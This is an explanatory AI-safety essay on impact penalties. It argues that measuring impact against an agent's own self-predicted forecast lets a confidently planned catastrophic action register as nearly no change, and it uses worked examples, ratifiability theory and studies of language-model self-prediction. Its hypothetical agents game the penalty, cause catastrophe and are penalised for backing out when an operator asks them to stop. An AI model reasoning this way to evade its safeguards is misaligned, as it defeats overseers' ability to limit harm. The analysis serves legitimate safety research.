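# Impact penalties and the confident agent: when a near-certain action counts as no change

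## What an impact penalty measures

An impact penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when it changes the world. An agent is any system that chooses its actions to score well on some goal, such as making paperclips or filtering spam. The people who build such systems can usually say what they want done but find it much harder to say what they want left alone, and an agent scored only on its task has no reason to leave anything alone. Damage done on the way to the goal is called a side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The agent walks into the vase because avoiding it isn't part of the goal.

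Current agents often cause more mundane side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that met the goal, so completing a task is weak evidence that an agent was careful. The benchmark can count these changes because it specifies what the user authorised, whereas impact penalties are meant for situations where nobody has specified this.

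### Why penalise change

An impact penalty gives an agent a reason to avoid large changes, whether or not its designers foresaw them. Listing the harms instead is difficult because, as Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the list has to grow as the agent gains power. It starts with killing people and soon needs clauses on imprisonment, lost happiness and the mere feeling of being unfree. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. Someone writing rules for broomsticks might well have forgotten to forbid self-replication. An impact penalty would still discourage it, because a legion of broomsticks and a flooded workshop amount to far more change than filling one cauldron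 requires.

Impact penalties rest on the assumption that "have fewer side effects" is a simpler idea than "avoid bad effects", because "bad" depends on everything people value. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives another argument, taken from earlier work, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is a rough proxy for harm.

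An impact penalty may not avoid human values entirely. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an awkward case in which an agent realises that its actions have tipped the Earth very slightly off balance and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. Somebody therefore still has to say which changes matter, and that takes some human values. Naiff and Goel think this is a smaller job than teaching an agent right and wrong, since people who disagree about whether an act is good can often agree that it is big. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

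### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's whole objective as

U = u − μR

The function u is the ordinary goal, such as the number of paperclips made. R is the penalty, which grows with how much the agent changes the world, and μ (mu) sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the goal.

The goal u has a ceiling. In an earlier sketch of the idea, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) imagined an agent that values each paperclip up to the thousandth and is indifferent to any more. Without the ceiling, the agent could always justify a larger R by making more paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein put no ceiling on R in the general scheme, but some versions of R have one. If R is a difference between two probabilities, it cannot exceed 1, so any further weight the penalty needs must come from μ.

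μ can be read as an exchange rate between u and R. Suppose a reckless plan would gain the agent 0.2 more in u than a careful plan, but would add 0.5 to R. The agent prefers the careful plan when μ × 0.5 is more than 0.2, which means μ must be above 0.4. A well-chosen μ should also allow useful changes. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. Walking around the vase takes only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to keep the agent from breaking it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

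Finding that rate is risky. One could start with μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow, or may not exist. They say a million small reductions might leave the agent doing nothing, and the next might lead it to do something dangerous. Adjusting μ also doesn't help if R itself is wrong. If R is zero for some action, μR is zero too, however large μ is.

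### Baseline, distance and model

To compute R, a designer has to choose what the agent compares the world with, how it measures the difference, and what produces the forecasts. Naiff and Goel treat these as separate problems, which is useful because any one of them can cause a bad result.

The baseline is the world, or the spread of possible worlds, with which the agent compares the result of its action. A poor baseline can spoil an otherwise reasonable penalty. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, while the agent has an unrelated errand. If the baseline is the world as it stood at the start, the penalty counts the eaten sushi as an irreversible change, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. This baseline is poor because it doesn't account for changes, such as the customer eating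 the sushi, that would happen without the agent's involvement.

Most proposals therefore compare forecasts of the same future under different suppositions. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Others use a null action, an action designated in advance as "doing nothing". One of these is attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Both are contrast baselines, meaning forecasts given one stated alternative. A marginal baseline is instead what the agent expects to happen overall, averaged over everything it might do.

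Distance is the rule that turns the gap between the result and the baseline into a number. This rule is also easy to get wrong. If it depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, every irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

The model generates the predictions, and in practice it is the agent's own model of the world. Naiff and Goel observe that the agent uses it to compute both the baseline and the departure from it. R therefore measures predicted change, and an error in the predictions is an error in the penalty. A sufficiently complete model of the world also includes the agent and some predictions about what the agent will do.

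### Coarse graining

Compared in full physical detail, the two forecasts would look completely different however gently the AI behaved. Every act moves atoms, those atoms move others, and the differences compound. Moreover, no fully described world has the AI both running and switched off, so each such world has probability zero under one forecast or the other. The usual answer is coarse graining, which means choosing a list of variables and treating any two worlds that agree on all of them as the same world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or even billions more. Nobody has to measure these quantities, since they serve only to sort worlds into groups. The AI's own electricity use must stay off the list because it would reveal whether the AI was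 on, but the electricity use of the whole county could be included. The hope is that no agent could seize power without changing a listed variable. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an agent already in control could set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the attempt has to affect a listed variable before it succeeds. Yudkowsky's Arbital article describes a grimmer version of this worry, in which the agent spreads across galaxies to keep everything on the course it would have taken without the agent.

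### Forecasts, evidence and causes

The remaining ideas come from probability theory. Write P(w) for the probability that the agent gives to a world w, or, after coarse graining, to a group of worlds. The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A on the assumption that B is true:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The conditional probability P(A | B) is undefined when P(B) is zero, which matters for an agent that has completely ruled out one of its own actions. The marginal probability P(A) is the probability of A without assuming B. The law of total probability connects the two. If the possibilities are divided into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, P(A) is the average of the probabilities of A in each case, weighted by the probability of each case. Judea Pearl explains this law in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of *Causality*.

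Take an agent with two available actions, one risky and one safe. The risky action leads to a catastrophe with probability 0.95 and the safe action with probability 0.01. The coarse graining is as crude as it could be, with one group of worlds that contain the catastrophe and one group of worlds that do not. Let p be the agent's self-prediction, the probability it assigns to its own taking of the risky action. Then

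P(catastrophe) = 0.95 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

If an agent thinks it is equally likely to take either action, p is 0.5 and its overall probability of catastrophe is 0.48. If p is 0.1, the overall probability falls to 0.104. This difference comes only from the agent's prediction of its own choice, since the risk of each action is the same in both cases.

A conditional probability reflects everything an event is evidence for, including things the event does not cause. The standard illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings storms. Suppose that pressure falls on one day in five, that the mercury drops on exactly those days, and that a storm follows on 60% of them but on only 5% of other days. Over all days, the chance of a storm is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.16.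 Someone who sees the mercury drop should raise their estimate to 0.6, but forcing the mercury down by hand reveals nothing about the air pressure and leaves the chance of a storm at 0.16.

Revising a storm forecast after seeing a barometer's mercury drop is conditioning, written P(storm|low mercury). Forcing the mercury down is an intervention, which Pearl writes P(storm|do(low mercury)). In a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an intervention deletes only the arrows that lead into the variable one sets, so setting it can change only what it causes.

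Like the mercury, an agent's action can be evidence of something it didn't cause. If an agent presses an alarm button only when it has seen smoke, learning that it will press the button is evidence of a fire. A penalty based on conditioning would count the fire towards the impact of pressing, while one based on intervention would not. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the causal alternative in a footnote but use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The example of the risky and the safe action has no hidden common cause unless one is added, so 0.95 and 0.01 are the right figures on either reading.

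One natural way to define R is as the shift in probability that comes from learning which action the agent takes. For the risky action, R is the distance between P(catastrophe|risky) and the marginal P(catastrophe). With p at 0.5, R is 0.95 − 0.48, or 0.47. With the safe action as the baseline, it would be 0.95 − 0.01, or 0.94. Philosophers who define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect have used both comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the choice between them as mostly immaterial, because whenever one comparison shows an increase, the other does too. That is reasonable when only the direction matters, but a penalty depends on the size of the shift. Because the marginal baseline moves with p, that size depends on how strongly the agent already expects to take the risky action.

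## Why a near-certain action registers as no change

An agent that is almost sure it will take the risky action learns almost nothing from the news that it does. If the penalty measures how much that news changes the agent's forecast, the penalty is close to zero. Similarly, suppose a city has announced for months that it will demolish a dam on Sunday. Residents who read on Monday that the dam is gone barely revise their expectations, even though the valley below it is now under water.

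### The argument

The argument has three premises, and there are decent reasons to accept each. The first is that the penalty for an action a is a distance between P(w|a), the forecast given that the agent takes the action, and P(w), the forecast without that information. The idea is that an important action is worth knowing about. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar idea in one of their proposals, where learning whether a low-impact AI is on should reveal no more about the future than learning any of a large number of other facts.

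The next premise is that P(w) is the agent's own forecast. Armstrong and Levinstein explain why they want R to depend on predictions with the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They want the breakfast to count as trivial, despite its momentous result, because nobody could have predicted that result. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* makes the same point about butterfly effects. Moving electrons inside a computer may have large effects on the world, but it hardly changes the AI's probability for any particular claim about it.

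The last premise is that this forecast includes the agent's self-prediction p. By the law of total probability,

P(w) = p × P(w|a) + (1 − p) × P(w|not a)

where "not a" covers everything else the agent might do. An agent that forecasts a future it will help to shape has to make some allowance for its own behaviour, and p is that allowance. (Philosophers dispute whether an agent that is still making up its mind can have such a p.)

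As p, the probability of action a, approaches 1, the term for not taking a vanishes and P(w) approaches P(w|a). The penalty is the distance between these two forecasts, so it approaches zero regardless of what the action does. Philosophers of science call a closely related difficulty the problem of old evidence.

### How fast the penalty shrinks

Substituting the formula for P(w) gives the exact rate:

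P(w|a) − P(w) = P(w|a) − p × P(w|a) − (1 − p) × P(w|not a)

P(w|a) − P(w) = (1 − p) × (P(w|a) − P(w|not a))

The last bracket is the true gap, the difference between the forecast if the agent takes the action and the forecast if it doesn't. The factor 1 − p is the agent's doubt that it will take the action. So the penalty measures the true gap multiplied by that doubt.

In the example with one risky and one safe action, the true gap is 0.94 at every value of p. The registered gaps are very different:

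| Self-prediction p (risky action) | Overall forecast of catastrophe | Registered gap, risky action | Registered gap, safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0194 | 0.9306 | 0.0094 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.9406 | 0.0094 | 0.9306 |
| 0.999 | 0.94906 | 0.00094 | 0.93906 |

The risky action is equally dangerous in every row, but the penalty reflects only a hundredth of the danger at p = 0.99 and a thousandth at p = 0.999.

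A better coarse graining doesn't help, even if it lists billions of variables. The identity holds for each group of worlds separately, so every disturbance shrinks by the same factor when measured against the marginal baseline. If p is 0.999, an agent could disturb every listed variable and only a thousandth of each disturbance would register.

The same factor applies to expected values. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is based on how much the expected value of each function in a large set of utility functions depends on whether the AI is on. Suppose a designer adapted this measure to single actions and the marginal baseline, and one of the functions counted deaths. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill a million people and that nobody would die without it. The true gap would be 940,000 expected deaths, but at p = 0.999 the penalty would register 940, which is a thousandth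 of the true gap but still a large number. A measure that weighs how bad the outcomes are can therefore still give a large penalty when the agent is confident, though it too falls to zero as p approaches 1 if the stakes are finite. A distance between probabilities ignores how bad the outcomes are, so high stakes can't keep it large.

### How much the worst action can cost

Total variation, a standard distance between two forecasts, is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Because the identity multiplies every difference by 1 − p, the total variation between P(w|a) and P(w) is 1 − p times the total variation between P(w|a) and P(w|not a). Total variation is at most 1, so the penalty is at most 1 − p.

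Two of the published formulas would be limited in the same way if they used the marginal baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest taking the largest difference for any group of worlds, which never exceeds the total variation. *The mathematics of reduced impact* considers adding the differences over all the groups, which gives exactly twice the total variation, so the limit is 2(1 − p).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the usual alternative in information theory. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts, using the probabilities in P(w|a) as weights:

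D(P(w|a) ‖ P(w)) = Σ P(w|a) × log(P(w|a) / P(w))

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is in bits. It has no upper limit in general, but here it is at most −log p. P(w) is the sum of p × P(w|a) and a second term that can't be negative, so P(w) is at least p × P(w|a), and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/p. The divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it can't exceed log(1/p), which equals −log p.

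At p = 0.99 this limit is 0.0145 bits. The penalty reaches it when the action leads only to worlds that none of the agent's other possible actions could bring about. An action certain to end all life would therefore receive this maximum penalty if every alternative were certain not to. The penalty for the risky action in the example is 0.0012 bits. If the safe action were the baseline, the same divergence would be about 6 bits.

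The inequality behind the limit is also a reason someone might choose the marginal baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein rule out the Kullback-Leibler divergence for comparing worlds where the AI is on with worlds where it is off. Each forecast gives probability zero to worlds that the other allows, so the divergence is infinite, and they suggest looking at bounded alternatives instead. Comparing P(w|a) with P(w) removes the infinity, because P(w) gives some probability to every world the action might produce. Unfortunately, the more probability it gives those worlds, the smaller the penalty for the action.

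Reversing the two forecasts gives D(P(w) ‖ P(w|a)), which is infinite whenever the action rules out an outcome the agent otherwise thinks possible, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator. Suppose the risky action leads to the catastrophe with certainty instead of with probability 0.95. At p = 0.99, the overall forecast still gives a probability of 0.0099 to avoiding it, so the original divergence is 0.014 bits and the reversed one is infinite.

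The reversed version is a poor safeguard, even though it gives the catastrophe an infinite penalty. If the moisture of one flowerpot is on the list of variables, watering the plant rules out a dry pot and receives the same infinite penalty. The infinite penalty is also easy to avoid. If the risky action leaves a one-in-a-million chance that the catastrophe won't happen, the reversed penalty falls to about 0.12 bits. With the original figures, where that chance is 5%, it is 0.0013 bits.

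### The average penalty is mutual information

An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can calculate its expected penalty by multiplying the penalty for each action by the probability of taking that action, then adding up the results. When the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this sum is the mutual information I(A;W) between the action and the world, which measures how much the action reveals about the world.

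Mutual information is also a difference between two uncertainties. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this form to measure how much an agent's situation reveals about the action it will select. For the action and the resulting world, it reads

I(A;W) = H(A) − H(A|W)

H(A) is the entropy of the action, or how uncertain the agent is about what it will do. H(A|W) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who could see the resulting world. The expected penalty is H(A) − H(A|W), and since H(A|W) can't be negative, the penalty is never more than H(A). With two actions, H(A) is 1 bit if the agent takes one of them with probability 0.5, 0.081 bits at 0.99 and 0.011 bits at 0.999. It is zero if the agent is certain what it will do, so the expected penalty is zero too.

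The average penalty also comes mostly from the safe action. In the example at p = 0.99, the expected penalty is 0.041 bits. About 97% of this comes from the one case in a hundred in which the agent takes the safe action and receives a penalty of 3.95 bits. A designer who saw the average fall during testing therefore could not conclude that the agent had become more careful, because it might only have become more predictable.

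Mutual information has the same dependence on action probabilities when researchers use it to measure an agent's influence over its surroundings. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. If the agent picks among them uniformly, the mutual information is only 0.081 bits, the same as the entropy of an agent that is 99% sure of its choice. Yet the agent fully controls which of the two states comes next. Empowerment avoids the problem by using the maximum mutual information over all action distributions. In this example the maximum is 1 bit, reached when the last action has probability one half.

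Empowerment therefore doesn't depend on self-prediction. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it is a property of the state, the environment and the available actions, not of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing among them. But this also makes it unsuitable as a direct replacement for the penalty. The risky and the safe action are available in the same state, and the empowerment of that state is the same whichever one the agent chooses.

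*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with the simpler problem of whether an agent has any control over what happens next. It too uses mutual information and aims for a measure that doesn't depend on the policy that produced the data. Any policy that gives every action some chance is enough for a yes-or-no answer, and the paper uses one that chooses actions uniformly at random. This works because, by the identity, if p is strictly between 0 and 1, the registered gap is zero only when the true gap is zero. An agent with p at 0.999 can therefore still detect that the risky action matters. But it can't tell from the registered gap alone how much the action matters, and a penalty depends on that amount.

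### What "any action counts as low impact" means

For any action and any positive threshold, however small, there is a state of belief in which the penalty for that action falls below the threshold. With total variation, it is enough that p, the probability the agent assigns to taking the action, exceeds 1 minus the threshold. It doesn't follow that there is a single state of belief in which the penalties for all actions are close to zero.

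The penalties can't all be small unless all the actions have nearly the same effects. In the two-action example, the registered gaps for the risky and the safe action always add up to 0.94, as the table shows, so when confidence lowers the penalty for the risky action, it raises the penalty for the safe one. With more actions, the penalties for any two of them add up to at least the total variation between their forecasts, because going from one forecast to the other through P(w) can't be shorter than going directly.

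This failure differs from one that Yudkowsky describes in Arbital's article, in which every action has the maximum impact because it disturbs every particle within its reach. A penalty that is the same for every action has no influence on the agent's choice. The marginal baseline does influence the choice, by favouring whatever the agent already expects to do. This works well if the agent expects to behave safely. At p = 0.01, the penalty is 0.9306 for the risky action and 0.0094 for the safe one, which is almost exactly what a designer would want. But if the agent expects to take the risky action, the same formula favours that action, so the expectation can lead the agent to take it.

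Raising μ, the weight on the penalty, makes this worse. Suppose the risky action gains the agent 0.2 more in u than the safe one. At p = 0.99, μ has to exceed about 21 before the risky action's penalty alone outweighs that gain. But at μ = 22, the penalty is about 20.5 for the safe action and only 0.2 for the risky one.

The agent also needn't be confident about any particular action. Suppose it has four plans that each lead to the same catastrophe with probability 0.95, and one safe plan. It gives each dangerous plan a probability of 0.2475 and the safe plan 0.01. The overall forecast of catastrophe is again 0.9406, and each dangerous plan registers a gap of 0.0094. The identity still holds, but the gap is now small mostly because the other factor, P(w|a) − P(w|not a), is small. If the agent doesn't carry out one dangerous plan, it will probably carry out another, so the two probabilities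 are nearly the same. The agent only needs to be confident that it will do something catastrophic, provided the coarse graining doesn't separate the ways of doing it.

At complete certainty (p = 1), the penalty for the expected action is exactly zero, and the penalty for any other action is undefined because the agent gives that action probability zero. If the expected action is risky, the agent therefore can't compare its penalty with that of a safe action.

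### Where the loophole comes from

The loophole follows from the formula and has no obvious discoverer. Neither Armstrong's 2012 post nor Armstrong and Levinstein's paper mentions it. Commenters on the post raise many other objections in a long thread, but not this one. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) explains the two most prominent later measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, and collects criticisms of the whole approach, but doesn't include the loophole.

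The most likely explanation is that these proposals didn't use the marginal baseline. Armstrong's post compares the world in which a newly designed AI exists with the world in which a random event has erased its code. The commenter who defends using the AI's beliefs compares one way of moving the electrons with another. Barnett describes both later measures with a baseline in which the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues report that most recent work uses a baseline in which the agent does nothing, either from the very beginning or from the previous step onwards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the previous-step version. Naiff and Goel come closest to the marginal baseline when they restate the idea that an impactful action is an informative one, but their formula compares the action with doing nothing.

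The loophole is still real. It is natural to judge an action's impact by how much learning of it would change the forecast, and to measure that change with mutual information. Someone who built a penalty this way without choosing a stated alternative would end up with the marginal baseline, perhaps without noticing. The error could go undetected for some time, since an agent that is unsure what it will do, or that expects to behave well, would get sensible penalties.

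Armstrong and Levinstein's design shows why the choice of baseline matters. They want X, the event that the AI is turned on, to have a probability of almost 1, because people who build an AI mean to use it. This is harmless in their design because they compare P(w|X) with P(w|not X), and neither depends on how likely X is. If they compared P(w|X) with P(w) instead, and X had a probability of 0.999, the AI would register only a thousandth of its impact from the moment it was turned on.

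## How confidence in an action can confirm itself

The self-prediction p, taken as given so far, depends on how the agent tends to act. When the agent's objective includes an impact penalty, how it acts also depends partly on p. Expecting to take the risky action lowers the penalty for it, which can lead the agent to take it. The loophole can therefore change what the agent does as well as how its impact is measured.

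### A worked example

Take the risky and the safe action again, with their true gap of 0.94. Suppose the risky action is worth 1 to the agent's goal u, the safe action is worth 0.1, and μ is 2. The registered gap is the true gap multiplied by the agent's doubt that it will take the action, so the scores are

U(risky) = 1 − 2 × 0.94 × (1 − p) = −0.88 + 1.88p

U(safe) = 0.1 − 2 × 0.94 × p = 0.1 − 1.88p

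| Self-prediction p (risky action) | Score of risky action | Score of safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.86 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −0.69 | −0.09 |
| 0.26 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.76 |

The scores are equal when 3.76p = 0.98, or p ≈ 0.26. The agent prefers the safe action below that value and the risky one above it.

A μ of 2 would be more than enough if the agent used the safe action as its baseline. The penalty for the risky action would then be the full 1.88 at every p, so the risky action would score −0.88 and the safe action 0.1. Any μ above 0.96 would lead the agent to choose the safe action.

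With the marginal baseline, an agent that expects to act safely does so, and one that expects to cause the catastrophe causes it. As p approaches 0, the safe action scores 0.1 and the risky one −0.88. As p approaches 1, the risky action scores 1 and the safe one −1.78. At p = 0.26 the two actions score about the same, but this balance is unstable. If p rises to 0.27, the risky action leads by 0.035, so the agent has a reason to take it more often, which raises p further. If p falls to 0.25, the safe action leads and p keeps falling.

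The penalty also discourages the agent from backing out. At p = 0.99, the agent receives a penalty of about 0.02 for going through with the catastrophe and 1.86 for changing its mind. Under the formula, the catastrophe counts as the normal course of events and preventing it counts as the disturbance. A request from the operator to stop would help only if it lowered p, and it would lower p only if the agent already expected to obey such requests.

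Raising μ moves the threshold, but not far enough. In general it is

threshold = 1/2 − (u(risky) − u(safe)) / (2 × μ × true gap)

At μ = 20 the threshold is 0.476, and no μ can raise it to one half as long as the risky action scores higher under u. An agent that initially considers the two actions equally likely therefore prefers the risky one at every μ. The problem is worse when several actions would cause the same catastrophe, because p is then their total probability. With four equally profitable dangerous plans and one safe plan, an agent that considers all five equally likely starts with p = 0.8.

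### Rewards that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, researchers usually assume that a reward depends on the situation and the action. Here it also depends on p. If the agent predicts itself accurately, p is the probability that its policy selects the risky action, so the reward depends on the policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, call this a Newcomblike decision process. One of their examples is a self-driving car that never takes risks. Other drivers learn this and cut it off, so careful driving works less well for a car that always drives carefully than for one that only sometimes does.

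The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both gains the agent an extra $1,000, yet agents that reliably take only the opaque box end up richer. In the impact penalty, the agent's own forecast takes the place of the predictor.

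Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it is still the best choice once the agent supposes that it has chosen it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) gave it a precise definition. In Skyrms's "Nice Demon" case, a demon predicts which of two acts a person will choose and arranges a reward for that act, so each act is best once the person expects to choose it. The impact penalty has the same structure. The reverse happens in "Death in Damascus", where a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts well, will be waiting in whichever city he picks. Neither choice is ratifiable, because once the man expects to choose one city, the other becomes the better choice.

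Bell and colleagues apply the idea to policies. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it selects has the highest expected reward available to an agent following that policy. The worked example has three such policies: always risky, always safe, and risky with probability 0.26. (The penalty is undefined for an action with probability zero, so this uses the limits of the scores.) A coordination game in their paper has the same pattern. The agent and an opponent following the same policy each gain 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The three ratifiable policies are always a, always b, and a with probability one third.

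### What learning agents converge to

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate and the learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy. They also prove that at least one such policy exists whenever the rewards change continuously with the policy, as they do here. A learner that stops exploring too early might never form accurate estimates for the actions it avoids. In that case they can guarantee only weak ratifiability, which requires the actions the policy selects to be equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this requirement because it selects only one action in each situation.

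These theorems don't rule out the catastrophe, because "always risky" is strongly ratifiable, but they do make lasting indecision unlikely. Bell and colleagues prove that when a learner's choices become nearly deterministic, any two actions that each keep a positive share of those choices in the long run must be equally good when played all the time. Here, always playing the risky action is worth 1 and always playing the safe one is worth 0.1, so if the shares settle, one action's share must approach 100%. The shares don't always settle in other problems. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which a broad class of learners almost surely never settles.

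The action a learner settles on depends on where it starts, and common training methods start it where it will come to favor the catastrophic action. A softmax learner chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated rewards. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and training usually lowers it over time. At a very high temperature, the learner takes both actions about equally often, so p is near 0.5, which is already above the threshold. If the reward estimates keep up with the policy as the temperature falls, p is about 0.92 at a temperature of 1 and 0.996 at 0.5. Lowering the temperature slowly helps learners reach a ratifiable policy in the paper's experiments, but it would lead this learner to the catastrophe.

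There is no agreed way for a rational agent to choose between several ratifiable options either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists this as an open problem. The problem arises in theories where what someone ought to do can depend on what they believe they will do. *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) examines such theories. One proposal, which the encyclopedia credits to Gallow and David Barnett, is to prefer the option with the higher degree of ratifiability, meaning the margin by which an option beats the alternative when the agent supposes it has chosen that option. The risky action's margin is 1 + 1.78, or 2.78, and the safe action's is 0.1 + 0.88, or 0.98, so the proposal recommends the catastrophe. It would do so at any μ, because the penalty adds the same amount to both margins and the difference between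 them depends only on u.

An agent that compares whole policies does even worse. The average score of a policy that takes the risky action with probability p is

p × U(risky) + (1 − p) × U(safe) = 0.1 − 2.86p + 3.76p²

This is 0.1 at p = 0, falls to about −0.44 near p = 0.38, and rises to 1 at p = 1. Fully predictable policies incur no penalty, so an agent choosing among them compares only u. It picks the catastrophic policy, which scores 1 rather than 0.1, as it would without the penalty.

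This is awkward because evaluating whole policies is otherwise a sensible remedy for Newcomblike problems. Bell and colleagues mention it as a way to avoid the failures of value-based learners, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) draws the same conclusion from their results. It would help in Newcomb's problem, where the best policy is to take one box but value-based learners that keep exploring can't settle on that policy because it isn't ratifiable. With this penalty, however, the highest-scoring policy is the one a designer most wants to avoid.

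### How an agent becomes confident

The simplest way for an agent to reach a high p is to have a deterministic policy and know what it is, which takes no unusual insight into itself. Ordinary decision problems, in which rewards don't depend on the policy, always have a deterministic optimal policy, so designers have little reason to keep an agent random after training. Many learners approach determinism gradually. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action it currently rates highest, except in a small fraction of cases, epsilon, when it tries something else. With two actions and epsilon at 0.01, p for its preferred action is 0.99. The registered gap for that action is then at most 0.01 before it is multiplied by μ, and it shrinks as the training schedule lowers epsilon.

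An agent could also predict its own action by reading or running its own code. Bell and colleagues point out that sampling can estimate an agent's action probabilities even if nobody can extract them exactly from its code. The agent could do this sampling itself. If it ran 1,000 copies of itself in the same situation and all of them took the risky action, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from repeated trials, would give p as 1,001/1,002. Randomising the policy wouldn't necessarily prevent the agent from predicting its action. Computers usually generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an agent that could read the seed could work out the draw before making it.

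Habits from training can have the same effect. Suppose an agent predicts its own actions from its record, and it chooses at random in its first 100 episodes, taking the risky action 50 times. Then p is 0.5, so the risky action scores higher and the agent starts taking it every time. After 1,000 episodes it has taken the risky action 950 times, and the penalty reflects only a twentieth of the true gap. An agent that had instead taken the safe action in 80 of its first 100 episodes would start at p = 0.2 and become safer with experience. A designer who had tested only that agent would have no reason to suspect the formula.

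An agent can also commit itself in advance, for example by signing a contract or handing the job to a machine that won't stop. Some defenders of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem accept a milder form of commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that before the problem arises, a rational person should cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational once it does. By the same reasoning, an agent facing this penalty should cultivate a firm disposition to take the risky action, because a firmer disposition lowers the penalty.

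An agent can become confident in an action just by thinking. Skyrms models deliberation as a process that starts with the agent unsure and ends with some act at probability 1. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation can change course even when the only new information comes from the deliberation itself. Suppose the agent begins at p = 0.5, notices that the risky action scores 0.06 and the safe one −0.84, and revises p upwards until it has made up its mind. Its forecast of catastrophe rises from 0.48 to 0.95 as it does so. If the penalty applies only to actions, it misses this rise, because the forecast has already changed by the time the agent acts. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies that the penalty uses the AI's current beliefs, which allows this to happen under the marginal baseline. A designer could measure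 impact against the agent's earlier beliefs instead, though that changes the baseline.

Current language models are poor at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured the behaviour of 12 models on nine evaluations, including how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pushback, and asked the models to predict their own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Fine-tuning can help. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model trained on the same behaviour. Singh,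 Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the model may just be simulating its own response, but that would be enough for the loophole. When Blandfort and Pawar tried fine-tuning, it also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict, which they call a fixed-point problem. So today's models probably can't reach a well-founded p near 1 by introspection in most situations. But the penalty depends on how confident an agent is, whether or not it is right, and a model with access to its own API can skip introspection. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances, but can find out by querying a copy of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves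 than from AI agents in general. This 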